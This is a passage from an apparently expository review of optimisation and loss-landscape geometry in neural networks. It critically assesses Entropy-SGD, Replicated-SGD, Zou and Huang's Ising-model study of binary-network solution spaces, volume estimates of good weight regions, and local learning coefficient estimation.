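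At such a β, volume has little effect on which minimum the objective favors. Pittorino and colleagues multiply both the loss and the distance term by β, and their version clearly favors the sharp minimum of the earlier example over the wide one. The sharp minimum's smaller volume is equivalent to only about 10^-8 of extra loss. Even if all directions of a network with 1.6 million weights showed the same contrast, the total would be 0.018. Random batches add noise, so the effective temperature is higher than β implies, but nobody chose it deliberately. The practical algorithm is therefore only loosely related to the objective that motivated it.

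Chaudhari and colleagues compared Entropy-SGD with SGD or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. In the table, passes through the data include those in the inner loop. The first three rows give the error in per cent, and the last two give the perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word or character. Lower is better for both measures.

| Network and data | Baseline | Passes | Entropy-SGD | Passes |
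|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 1.39 ± 0.03 | 66 | 1.37 ± 0.03 | 120 |
| LeNet (convolutional), MNIST digits | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 100 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 80 |
| All-CNN (convolutional), CIFAR-10 photographs | 7.71 ± 0.19 | 180 | 7.81 ± 0.09 | 160 |
| Recurrent, Penn Tree Bank (words) | 78.6 ± 0.26 | 55 | 77.66 ± 0.17 | 25 |
| Recurrent, *War and Peace* (characters) | 1.226 ± 0.01 | 40 | 1.217 ± 0.005 | 25 |

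The two methods perform equally well on images. The recurrent networks improved slightly, and the number of passes fell by roughly half. This reduction is the most useful result in the table, but it required careful tuning of the momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. The MNIST comparison was also uneven, because the Entropy-SGD runs randomly switched off 15 or 25 per cent of units during training instead of 50 per cent.

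Plain Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient descent without Entropy-SGD's inner loop, did worse than either method. Its error was 0.63 per cent for LeNet after 300 passes and 9.89 per cent for All-CNN after 500. Noise alone therefore does not explain why Entropy-SGD is competitive.

It is not clear that wide valleys explain Entropy-SGD's results. The method is based on the idea that a wide valley is worth some extra loss, yet it consistently ended with a lower training loss than the baseline. Chaudhari and colleagues also derived a bound under which Entropy-SGD generalises better than SGD, but the derivation assumes that no curvatures are close to zero. They called this assumption unrealistic, and when they measured a small trained network, about 94 per cent of its curvatures were close to zero.

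### A comparison on larger image classifiers

Pittorino and colleagues tested Entropy-SGD and Replicated-SGD, a version of the coupled-copies method with three copies. The copies usually trained separately for ten steps between pulls towards their average. The first three columns of results give test errors in per cent for the same total number of passes through the data. In the last column, each copy makes that many passes, which triples the computation.

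| Data and network | SGD | Replicated-SGD | Entropy-SGD | Replicated-SGD, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 16.5 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 2.1 | 2.2 | not tested | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 13.8 | 13.5 | not tested | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-100, EfficientNet-B0 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
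| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 45.2 | 41.5 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 41.4 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 38.9 |

With equal compute, the gains reach three or four percentage points on Tiny ImageNet but are almost zero for PyramidNet and EfficientNet. The last column looks better throughout, but the table includes no SGD run with three times the compute, so some of that gain may come from more training.

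By their own account, Pittorino and colleagues tuned the baselines only lightly. They used a deliberately simple procedure for ResNet-18 and trained PyramidNet for 300 passes instead of the 1,800 in earlier work. In some cases, Replicated-SGD also used a different learning rate from the baseline, including one five times as high for the small convolutional network. A better-tuned baseline could therefore reduce the advantage.

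The coupling strength γ also has to be tuned. The proposed schedule for Replicated-SGD starts with a γ that makes the attraction as large as the loss, then raises it by a factor of 10,000, but the starting value was set by hand for several networks. For Entropy-SGD, no rule was found that always worked, although only the order of magnitude of γ seemed to matter.

Zecchina and Perrupato write that algorithms inspired by the geometry of dense regions perform exceptionally well and are widely used in machine learning. On random patterns, these algorithms need far fewer steps than simulated annealing, but experiments on images show only modest gains. The evidence on language is even more limited, since the largest language model in these two studies was a recurrent network with 66 million weights, less than a thousandth the size of today's large models.

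### Cheaper noise and copies that repel

More recent work keeps the aim of finding flat regions but changes the method. Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, wanted to avoid the extra cost. Entropy-SGD, they note, doubles the memory. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a popular method that minimises the highest loss within a small radius, needs two gradients for every update. Their own method needs only one. It adds Gaussian noise of size σ to the weights, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights, together with a second dose of noise. For small σ, this amounts on average to minimising

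L(w) + (σ²/2) × (the sum of the curvatures in all directions)

In the one-weight example, the wide minimum has the lower average loss once σ exceeds about 0.1. The curvature penalty grows much faster than the local-entropy cost, since raising a curvature from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the penalty by 100 but adds only 2.3 to the local-entropy cost. The average loss depends on how high the loss is at nearby points, whereas local entropy measures how much of the nearby region has low loss.

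β determines σ, so the method has no separate setting for it. Bruno and colleagues proved that, if the loss is smooth enough, the method approximately samples from a distribution favouring low values of this objective. The proof doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose training loss has kinks. The researchers report that the method matched or beat competing methods at image classification and at recognising unfamiliar inputs, using the same amount of computation as ordinary SGD.

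In Replicated-SGD, the coupled copies of the network end up practically identical. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Training for Collaborative Flat Optima Recovery in Deep Learning* (Dimlioglu and Choromanska, 2025) also couples copies, but adds a repulsion that keeps them apart. Each worker, usually one graphics processor, trains its own copy for a while, then moves it a fraction a of the way towards the average of all copies and a fixed distance b away from that average.

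The inward and outward moves cancel at a distance of b/a from the average. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a copy three units from the average moves 0.3 inwards and 0.2 outwards, while a copy one unit away moves 0.1 inwards and 0.2 outwards. Both drift towards a distance of 2. Dimlioglu and Choromanska proved that the average distance approaches b/a as the learning rate shrinks and the number of workers grows.

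The result does not depend on how wide the valley is, so the distance between the copies indicates flatness only if their losses are also low. Dimlioglu and Choromanska report lower test errors and much less communication than with averaging after every step. The baselines were reasonably strong, with four workers using attraction alone reaching an error of 4.2 per cent on CIFAR-10.

### What ordinary gradient descent already does

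The small gains over good baselines would make sense if ordinary SGD already favoured dense regions. The step size alone creates part of such a preference. In a valley with curvature c, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 - ηc. If ηc is greater than 2, the distance grows and the weights leave the valley. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle in the wide minimum of the earlier example but not in the sharp one.

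The noise from small batches also steers training toward flatter minima. Huang and Deng compare this noise to a temperature and explain that it tends to be strongest where the loss is steeply curved, so it drives weights out of sharp minima more easily than out of flat ones. Pittorino and colleagues cite an experiment by Nitish Keskar and colleagues in which large batches, which are less noisy, led to sharper minima than small batches did.

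Chaudhari and colleagues measured the curvature after ordinary training. In a convolutional network with about 47,000 weights, trained with Adam, about 94 per cent of the curvatures were below 0.0001 in size, while the largest was almost 40. Results were similar for a small recurrent network. Some flat directions exist whatever the training method, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling the weights going into a hidden unit and halving those coming out of it leaves the output unchanged.

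Training methods can be tested more directly on small networks, where belief propagation can estimate the local entropy itself. SBPI reaches dense regions in the binary perceptron, although it isn't designed to seek them. Pittorino and colleagues trained a committee machine with nine hidden units to tell dresses from coats in 500 small images, with 50 runs per method. SGD found denser regions when the scale of the weights grew slowly than when it grew quickly, and Entropy-SGD and Replicated-SGD found denser regions still.

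## The coupling field applied to a trained deep network

Researchers can count a perceptron's solutions directly with replica formulas and message passing. Zou and Huang considered this too hard for networks with more than two layers, so they collected many trained networks, fitted a simpler statistical model to their weights, and applied the coupling field to that model.

### Two million trained networks

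The network had 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 15 units each and ten outputs, one for each digit. It had 675 weights, each +1 or -1, with 300 in the first layer, 225 in the middle and 150 in the last. To match the 20 inputs, Zou and Huang reduced each MNIST image to its top 20 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. These retain about 64.5 per cent of the variance.

Training adjusted the probability that each binary weight was +1, rather than the weight directly. Each weight had a real parameter θ and was +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^-θ), which is 50 per cent at θ = 0 and 95 per cent at θ = 3. A hidden unit's weighted sum combines many of these random weights, so it is roughly Gaussian, with a mean and variance that depend smoothly on the θs. Ordinary gradient methods can therefore train the θs.

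Each run started from random θs and made 50 passes through the data. Zou and Huang then drew ten binary networks from the trained probabilities and kept the one with the best test accuracy, provided it reached 80 per cent. Repeating this produced two million configurations with test accuracies between 80 and 83 per cent. A "solution" in this study is therefore a configuration that reaches a threshold of test accuracy but still makes many errors. In their experiments, networks of this kind never fitted the training data perfectly.

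There are 2^675, or about 10^203, possible configurations, so two million is a tiny sample. Even if all two million lay at the same distance from a reference, counting them would give an entropy of only ln(2,000,000)/675 = 0.021, compared with an upper limit of 0.611 at d = 0.3. Computing an entropy curve requires counting configurations outside the sample, which was the purpose of the fitted model.

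### Fitting an Ising model to the weights

The model gives each configuration σ the probability

P(σ) = exp(Σ_(i<j) J_ij σ_i σ_j + Σ_i h_i σ_i) / Z

The couplings J_ij work as they do in a spin glass, and a positive bias h_i makes weight i likely to be +1. Here, both come from data. The distribution they define has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same means and pairwise correlations, so it adds no assumptions about the weights beyond those averages.

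For 675 weights, the model has 227,475 couplings and 675 biases. The fit adjusts them in small steps, raising a coupling if its two weights agree more often in the collected networks than in the model and lowering it if they agree less often. Computing the model's averages exactly would mean summing over all 10^203 configurations, so Zou and Huang approximated them with message passing. They stopped when the root-mean-square error fell below 0.01, or after 300 steps.

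They also tested the model on correlations among three weights, which it had not been fitted to. In a random selection of 200 weights, it predicted about 82 per cent of these correlations to within 0.015. A second fitting method, which set most of the couplings to zero, gave the same qualitative results.

The procedure comes from neuroscience. Huang and Toyoizumi (2016), in *Clustering of neural codewords revealed by a first-order phase transition*, had fitted such a model to recordings of 60 nerve cells from a retina, with each cell either active or silent. When they varied a coupling field towards an observed activity pattern, the distance jumped and showed hysteresis. The jump disappeared when they fitted only the average activity of each cell and left out the couplings. It has to, because without couplings

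q = (1/N) Σ_i σ*_i tanh(h_i + x σ*_i)

and this changes smoothly with x whatever the biases are.

### Sweeping the field in three cases

Zou and Huang took one of the collected configurations as the reference σ* and added x Σ_i σ*_i σ_i to the exponent. This only changes each bias from h_i to h_i + xσ*_i, so the message-passing equations still apply. They lowered x from 3 to -3 and then raised it again. At x = 3, a weight with h_i = 0 and no couplings differs from the reference with probability 0.0025, so the sweep can start with at most about two weights different from the reference.

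At each x, the equations give the mean of every weight, and from these the overlap q and the distance d. The entropy is

s = f + ε - xq

where ε is the energy per weight. In the perceptron calculation this extra term was zero because all solutions had zero energy. The published curves are averages over 20 references with low energy in the fitted model. References with medium or high energy gave similar results.

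Zou and Huang did this for three cases.

| | More data than weights | Fewer data than weights | No hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer sizes | 20-15-15-10 | 20-15-15-10 | 20-10 |
| Weights | 675 | 675 | 200 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 500 | 60,000 |
| Images per weight (α) | 89 | 0.74 | 300 |
| Required test accuracy | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Configurations collected | 2 million | 1 million | 0.5 million |
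| Distance as x changes | Continuous | Continuous | Jumps |
| Hysteresis | None | None | Yes |

In both deep cases, the distance at each x did not depend on the direction of the sweep, and the entropy curve had no gaps. Holding the energy at the reference's value lowered the curve between d = 0.1 and d = 0.9 but produced only a negligible hysteresis loop. In the shallow network, the distance jumped, leaving a range of distances that no field could reach, and around low-energy references it jumped twice.

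Zou and Huang concluded that the deep network's good configurations form one large connected set, while the shallow network's break up into clusters. They saw this as a benefit of depth. The results were qualitatively the same whether there were more or fewer images than weights.

They also solved a related set of mean-field equations from 2,000 random starting points. The free energies of the solutions formed a single peak in the deep cases and two peaks in the shallow one. This confirms the result for the fitted model, but it isn't independent evidence about the network, because the equations use the same couplings and biases.

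### States of the model that are not solutions

The sweep is informative about the network only if typical states of the Ising model are solutions. In the deep network they are not, as a simulation by Zou and Huang shows. Starting from a collected solution, they changed one weight at a time, accepting or rejecting each change according to the Ising probabilities. The test accuracy drifted towards chance, about 10 per cent for ten digits. In the shallow network, the same procedure stayed in the basin around the starting point.

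Zou and Huang took the drift as a sign that no high barriers surround the solution. But the simulation crossed no barrier in the Ising model because that model hardly distinguishes solutions from useless configurations. The simulation left the set of solutions, so it can't show that the set is connected. They recommend drawing accurate networks from the trained probabilities instead of the Ising model.

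A small example shows how far apart the two landscapes can be. Suppose three weights form a solution whenever their product is +1. The solutions are then

+++, +−−, −+−, −−+

Each weight is +1 in half of the solutions, and each pair of weights agrees in half of them. All the means and pairwise correlations are therefore zero, so the fitted model has no biases or couplings and makes all eight configurations equally likely. Its entropy curve is smooth and equals the upper limit. But half of the configurations aren't solutions, and changing a single weight never turns one solution into another.

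If a network's 675 weights form 225 such groups, and every group has to satisfy the condition, the fitted model still treats each weight as a coin flip, but only one in 2^225 of its states is a solution. A test on three-weight correlations would barely detect the error, because the model gets only 225 of about 51 million triples wrong. Real networks needn't look like this, but the example shows that the solution set can be disconnected even when the curve is smooth and the model matches most triples well.

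The model also can't represent an isolated solution. A single violated pattern rules out a configuration in the binary perceptron, but an Ising model with finite couplings and biases gives every configuration a nonzero probability, so changing a weight only makes a configuration more or less likely. The entropy therefore rises from zero at short distances around any reference, even one whose neighbours all fail in the real network.

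The entropy at x = 0, which Zou and Huang use as a rough estimate of the number of solutions, could be too high or too low. The model has the highest entropy compatible with the measured averages, so if the fit is exact, its entropy is an upper limit on the entropy of the distribution that training produces. The real distribution could be much more concentrated. The estimate also leaves out solutions that this training method never finds.

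### A middle layer that looks random

The most surprising result was that, with 60,000 training images, the entropy curve of the 225 weights in the middle layer alone almost reached the upper limit, as if nearly every setting of them could occur in a good network. The first layer was the most constrained, and the last layer's curve was similar to that of the whole network. With 500 images, the middle layer still had the highest entropy but was further from the limit. Zou and Huang compared the middle layer to a liquid, whose particles can move freely.

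The couplings among the middle weights were close to zero, and their biases were all about -0.0065. A bias of that size alone makes a weight +1 in 49.7 per cent of cases. The distribution of biases in the first layer had about as many distinct peaks as there are inputs, and the distribution in the last layer had about as many as there are outputs. Zou and Huang interpreted these peaks as redundant encoding of the input and robust decoding of the output.

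A simpler explanation is that the hidden units in a layer are interchangeable. The unit that detects a loop in the digit might be number 3 in one training run and number 11 in the next. Averaged over many runs, all weights from the same input must therefore have the same mean. This gives 20 values for the first layer and, by the same argument, ten for the last. A middle weight connects two interchangeable units, so all 225 share one value. The fitted biases have this pattern, and it would appear however tightly the data constrained each network.

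The effect on the entropy can be large. As an extreme case, suppose every run produced the same middle layer except for the order of its units. There are 15! × 15!, or about 1.7 × 10^24, possible orders, so the entropy of the middle layer would be at most 0.25 per weight. But if the layer's positive and negative weights were scattered irregularly, averaging over the orders would leave means and pairwise correlations close to zero. The fitted model would then give an entropy near 0.69 per weight, or more than 10^67 middle layers.

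Zou and Huang examined the effect of permutations. To recognise configurations that differ only in the order of their hidden units, they ranked the units by their average input for images of the digit 1. They found no such copies in the original data, as one would expect with 10^24 orders and two million networks. When they added permuted copies, the entropy rose, but the curve kept its general shape and did not change close to the reference. This makes it unlikely that permuted copies create the smooth shape, but the test they describe doesn't remove the effect of averaging over differently ordered networks. Removing it would require putting the hidden units of all the networks in a common order before fitting, then comparing the layers again.

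### Freezing the middle layer

A different experiment better supports the high entropy of the middle layer, because it uses real networks instead of the Ising model. Zou and Huang took a larger network with layers of 784, 100, 100 and 10 units, fixed the middle weights at random signs and trained only the other two layers. The network still learned to classify the digits, even though 10,000 of its 89,400 weights were never trained.

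Networks can thus perform well with randomly chosen middle layers, and there are far more such layers than permutations of a single layer. However, the outer layers were trained around the frozen middle layer, so the test doesn't show that the middle weights of a finished network can change freely while the outer layers stay fixed. The comparison with a liquid might suggest that they can, and one could test this by randomising the middle layer after training and measuring the accuracy again.

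Yoshino's *From complex to simple* (2019) had already predicted a liquid centre, using the replica method for deep networks of threshold units. If such a network is deep enough, the data freeze the layers close to the input and output while the central ones remain free. Zou and Huang saw their result as the same phenomenon, although their outer layers were only more constrained than the central ones, not frozen.

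The prediction relied on an approximation that is invalid for fully connected layers. Yoshino (2023), in *Spatially heterogeneous learning by a deep student machine*, avoided this problem by connecting each unit to a random selection of units in the previous layer. The random wiring also makes the hidden units distinguishable, so permuting them can't make the centre look freer than it is. In simulations with labels from a teacher network, the student's weights resembled the teacher's near the input and output and much less in the centre. The boundary between these regions was blurred in networks of limited width.

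Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine*, found the same arrangement with real images. They trained a network with ten layers of real-valued weights to tell handwritten zeros from ones, simulating the thermal motion of the weights and hidden-unit activity at a very low temperature. Later they copied the whole system, gave the copies different random velocities and continued the simulation. The copies soon lost nearly all resemblance in the central layers but stayed similar in the layers near the input and output. The copies started with their hidden units in the same order, so this difference between layers doesn't come from separate training runs ordering the units differently.

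The evidence for a weakly constrained centre is therefore stronger than the fitted model alone could provide, but it comes from small networks. The 2025 experiment mostly used hidden layers of 5 to 40 units.

### Does depth explain the difference?

Permutations also complicate the comparison between the deep and shallow networks. The shallow network has no hidden units. Each of its 200 weights connects one input to one digit and has the same role in every training run, so its correlations with other weights survive averaging. In the deep network, averaging over differently ordered hidden units can cancel positive and negative correlations. A jump requires strong enough couplings, and Zou and Huang found a broader spread of couplings in the shallow network. The jump may therefore be absent in the deep network partly because its hidden units are interchangeable, and not because its solutions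 are connected.

The shallow network also had fewer weights, and its model used half a million configurations instead of two million. Its required accuracy, 70 per cent, was lower than in the main deep case, but this can't explain the difference, since the deep network trained on 500 images had the same threshold and still gave a smooth curve.

Zou and Huang repeated the analysis of the deep network with 500 training images from Fashion-MNIST, a data set of clothing images. The curve was again smooth, although the whole network's entropy was now almost as high as its middle layer's. The fit was worse, with an error of up to 0.085. They did not report results for a shallow network on these images, so the evidence for the jump comes from one small architecture and one data set.

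Other studies have looked for barriers in deep networks directly, with mixed results. In Yoshino's simulations, a simple Monte Carlo search started from random weights and reached typical solutions without crossing barriers. In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) trained networks with six hidden layers and real-valued weights to separate even from odd digits. They added random noise during training and measured how quickly the weights moved away from their earlier values. In a glass, particles rattle in a cage of neighbours for a long time before they escape. The weights showed no such delay, and their relaxation time did not diverge at any temperature above zero.

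At low temperatures, however, the networks aged, meaning that their behaviour depended on how long they had been running. They also had many separate minima when the penalty on large weights was weak. Noisy training can therefore move easily around a landscape that isn't smooth in every respect. None of these experiments repeated the coupling-field comparison of deep and shallow networks.

### Sampling by training and counting verified networks

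Zou and Huang generated all their configurations with one training method, then selected among them for test accuracy. Their sample may represent only the rare part of the solution set that training reaches, as in the binary perceptron, where efficient algorithms don't find typical solutions. This part matters most in practice, but its shape is weak evidence about the shape of the rest.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared the test accuracy of typical solutions with that of trained networks, using networks with 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights. In their basic network, the most common test accuracy among all configurations that classified 300 MNIST training images correctly was 66.6 per cent, while gradient descent reached 83.2 per cent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The number of configurations falls steeply on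 either side of the most common accuracy, so the trained networks are extremely rare among those that fit the data. Zou and Huang's smaller training set, with 500 images, is between these two sizes.

To count the configurations, Pakman and colleagues used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which doesn't need a fitted model. It divides configurations into classes, here by training and test accuracy, and keeps an estimate g of the number in each class. At every step it changes a few weights, runs the new network on the images and accepts the change with probability

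min(1, g(old class) / g(new class))

It then multiplies g for its current class by a factor greater than 1, which makes it less likely to stay there or return. Once it has visited all the classes about equally often, it reduces the factor and continues. The estimates converge to the relative sizes of the classes, including extremely rare ones.

Mele, Menichetti and colleagues had earlier used the algorithm in *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) to count binary networks with zero or one hidden layer at every level of training error. Because they covered the whole range of errors, they could convert relative counts into absolute ones by setting the total to 2^N.

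The same method could classify configurations by distance from a reference as well as by accuracy. This would give an entropy curve for a deep network, with every configuration the algorithm visits checked on the images. Neither study did this. It would take a lot of computing time for large networks. The longest run that Pakman and colleagues list took 645 hours, but the network that Zou and Huang studied has less than a hundredth as many weights.

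## Measuring the volume of good weights around a trained network

For a network with real-valued weights, the quantity to measure is the volume of good configurations around the trained weights w*. This volume is hard to measure because the network tolerates large weight changes in some directions and almost none in others.

### Why random sampling fails

In a network with 1,000 weights, the good configurations might form an ellipsoid centred on w* that extends 1 unit from w* along 500 of its axes and 100 units along the other 500. This ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of the two lengths.

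It is impractical to estimate the ellipsoid's volume by drawing random points from a box around it and counting those that fall inside. To fall inside, a point has to lie within 1 unit of w* along all 500 narrow axes, which happens with a probability of at most 10^-1000.

One could also draw rays from w* in random directions and measure the distance r at which each one leaves the ellipsoid. The volume is proportional to the average of r^1000. This method misses the wide directions, because a random ray has a component along every axis and the narrow axes limit its length inside the ellipsoid to about 1.4 units. Using 1.4 instead of 10 makes the volume too small by a factor of about 10^850.

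With infinitely many rays the average would be correct, because a few rays run almost entirely along the wide axes and are long enough to make up the difference. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, show that a typical r² is close to the harmonic mean of the squared lengths, while the volume depends on their geometric mean. Sending out more rays helps very little. In the ellipsoid, a ray one standard deviation longer than usual counts about five billion times as much as a usual one, so the longest ray in a sample supplies nearly the whole estimate. (Their formula for the variance of the log-volume has one factor of N too many. For this ellipsoid it would give a spread about thirty times too large.)

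### Rays that favour flat directions

Scherlis and Belrose count a configuration of weights as part of the good region if its outputs differ from the trained network's by less than 0.01 nats of Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The same must hold at every point on the straight line between the configuration and w*. The ordinary volume of this region can be infinite because some weights, such as those attached to unused pixels, have no effect. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure the probability that the network's random initialisation would land in the region.

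To sample the wide directions more often, the method multiplies each random direction u by a matrix P that stretches it along the flatter axes, then uses binary search to find the distance r to the boundary along v = Pu. For ordinary volume, each ray contributes r^N/|v|^N, where dividing by |v|^N corrects for favouring some directions. In the ellipsoid above, the ideal P shrinks the narrow axes to a tenth and stretches the wide ones tenfold. Every ray then contributes exactly 10^1000, the correct value.

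Nobody knows the ideal P for a real network. Scherlis and Belrose built their P from the Adam optimiser's running averages of squared gradients, which show roughly how strongly each weight affects the loss. On a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, using the diagonal of the curvature matrix worked about as well. Using the full matrix would be ideal if the region of good weights were an ellipsoid, but it hardly improved on unstretched rays, and they could not explain why.

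The largest network they tested was Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights. They estimated that a random initialisation would land in the region of good weights around the trained network with a probability of one in 10^360,000,000, equivalent to about 39 bits per weight. They interpret this bit count as the length of a description of the network, but storing each weight at standard precision takes only 32 bits. Either the estimated probability is far too small or the trained weights lie so far from typical initial values that the initialisation distribution describes them badly.

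The estimated volume fell during training. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, adding a term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. This network ended up with a smaller volume than a normally trained one, although its volume had been larger for much of training.

The method takes little compute, since it used between 100 and 3,000 rays per network and each ray needs only a few evaluations of the network. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^-m, so the result is in effect a lower limit. But comparing two lower limits does not show which volume is larger, because one limit may be further below its true volume than the other. Scherlis and Belrose had no true volumes to check their estimates against.

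Lowering the limit on the KL divergence shrank the estimated volume for Pythia 31M roughly as the limit to the power N/2. This would be expected if every direction affected the outputs quadratically, but the method could give the same result even if many directions had no effect. Suppose that only 500 of 1,000 directions matter and the rest have a fixed range. The true volume then shrinks as the limit to the power 250. But every random ray has some component along the directions that matter, so its length r shrinks as the square root of the limit, and the estimate, which depends on r^1000, shrinks as the limit to the power 500.

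### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate the exponent itself and leave the absolute volume aside. Let V(ε) be the volume of configurations near w* whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many parameter settings give the same function, shows that for small ε

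V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m-1)

where c is a constant and m is a positive integer, often 1. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

In a quadratic bowl with k dimensions, the loss rises by ½(c_1 w_1² + … + c_k w_k²). The configurations whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with half-widths √(2ε/c_i). Each half-width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the volume is proportional to ε^(k/2) and λ = k/2.

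If the loss rises as w⁴ in one dimension, it stays within ε when w is between -ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). The length of this interval is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the interval by a factor of 10, compared with 100 for a quadratic loss. A direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

The logarithm appears where sets of minima cross. A network with two weights that outputs w_1 w_2 x and should always output zero has a loss proportional to (w_1 w_2)². Both axes consist entirely of minima. If we restrict the weights to between -1 and 1 and set the constant to 1, the area within ε is

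4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2 at the point where the axes cross.

Curvature changes c but not λ. In the earlier one-weight example of local entropy, the sharp and wide minima have curvatures of 100 and 1. Both have λ = 1/2, but at any small ε the wide one has ten times the volume. A low λ is therefore not the same as a high local entropy. The advantage of λ is that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, even one that changes the volume.

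### A sampler held near the trained weights

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling configurations w with probability proportional to

exp(-nβL(w) - (γ/2)|w - w*|²)

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example and β is 1/ln n. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (⟨L(w)⟩ - L(w*))

where the angle brackets denote the average over the samples.

The case m = 1 without the confining term shows why this works. The volume with an excess loss close to ε is proportional to the derivative of V, and so to ε^(λ-1). The sampler multiplies this by e^(-nβε). The average of ε under the resulting distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ. In physics this is the rule that each quadratic direction has an average energy of half the temperature.

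The term with γ has the same form as the squared-distance coupling field, but here it only confines the sampler. Lau and colleagues keep γ fixed during an estimate and record the loss, whereas to draw an entropy curve they would have to vary γ and record the distance. They estimate a single exponent for the neighbourhood of w*, which doesn't give the number of good configurations at any particular distance. Scherlis and Belrose suggest combining a sequence of such sampling runs to estimate a volume, which would be slower than sending out rays but perhaps more accurate.

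The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). In each step it moves the weights by

-(η/2) [nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w - w*)]

where L_B is the loss on a small batch of examples and η is the step size. It then adds Gaussian noise with variance η to every weight. A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

### What the estimate includes

With a finite amount of data, the estimate depends on curvature after all. A quadratic direction with curvature c contributes

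½ × nβc/(nβc + γ)

and not the full ½. The table gives this contribution for a million training examples.

| Curvature c | Contribution with γ = 1 | Contribution with γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| 0.001 | 0.493 | 0.210 |
| 0.00001 | 0.210 | 0.004 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |

The exact exponent counts all four directions equally, but the sampler effectively counts only those with curvature well above γ/(nβ). A stronger confining term therefore lowers the estimate.

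The step size introduces another error. In a quadratic direction where the confining term is negligible, full-gradient steps of size η raise the contribution from ½ to

½ / (1 - ηnβc/4)

Lau and colleagues warn that too large a step leads to overestimates and too short a run to underestimates. With a million examples, a direction with a curvature of 40, roughly the largest that Chaudhari and colleagues found in a small network, contributes 8 per cent too much at a step size of 10^-7 and 3.6 times the correct amount at 10^-6. Above 1.4 × 10^-6 the sampler diverges. But at 10^-7 a direction with a curvature of 0.001 takes about 270,000 steps to settle, and it contributes too little until then. For networks whose loss is not quadratic, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the size of the step-size bias as an open problem.

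The sampler may also drift away from the minimum where it started. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), small steps pull it from less singular sets of minima towards more singular ones, so an estimate meant for an ordinary minimum could partly reflect a different one nearby. The theory doesn't cover ReLU networks.

### Tests against exact coefficients

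Deep linear networks are the main test case. They multiply their input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinear function in between. Many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the minima are not simple bowls, but Miki Aoyagi has derived a formula for the smallest coefficient among the best solutions. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with this formula for more than 500 networks with between about 1,000 and 100 million weights. The estimates agreed well with the formula across the whole range, and each test took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

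Lau and colleagues ran the sampler at a randomly chosen best solution, but the formula gives the smallest coefficient of any best solution. The formula's value was therefore only a lower limit on the correct answer, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed solutions for which they could calculate the exact coefficient at the sampler's starting point. They tested networks of up to 100 million weights for the most degenerate solutions, which have the smallest coefficient. For other solutions, the exact calculation was feasible only up to about 10,000 weights.

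All five samplers tested gave the right average at some step size, but a significant fraction of the SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where SGLD was accurate. SGLD also underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions, though it was accurate elsewhere. Two versions of SGLD that adapt the step size to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes and varied less, but they overestimated the coefficient at the less degenerate solutions. Comparing estimates from different points in training can therefore be misleading if the degeneracy changes between them.

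No theorem guarantees that the samplers work on deep linear networks. If the loss rises as w⁴, its gradient grows as w³, so once noise carries a sampler far enough from the minimum, each step overshoots by more than the last. The usual proofs rule this out by assuming that the gradient grows at most linearly, but in deep linear networks it can grow faster. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard it as an open problem why the samplers still do well and what keeps them in a limited region.

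The settings that Lau and colleagues used suggest that the length of the run greatly limits how far the weights move. For their largest networks they took 50,000 steps with η = 2 × 10^-8 and γ = 1. A weight that doesn't affect the loss moves only about 0.03 in that time, whereas the confining term would let it spread over a distance of about 1, so γ has almost no influence on the result in such directions.

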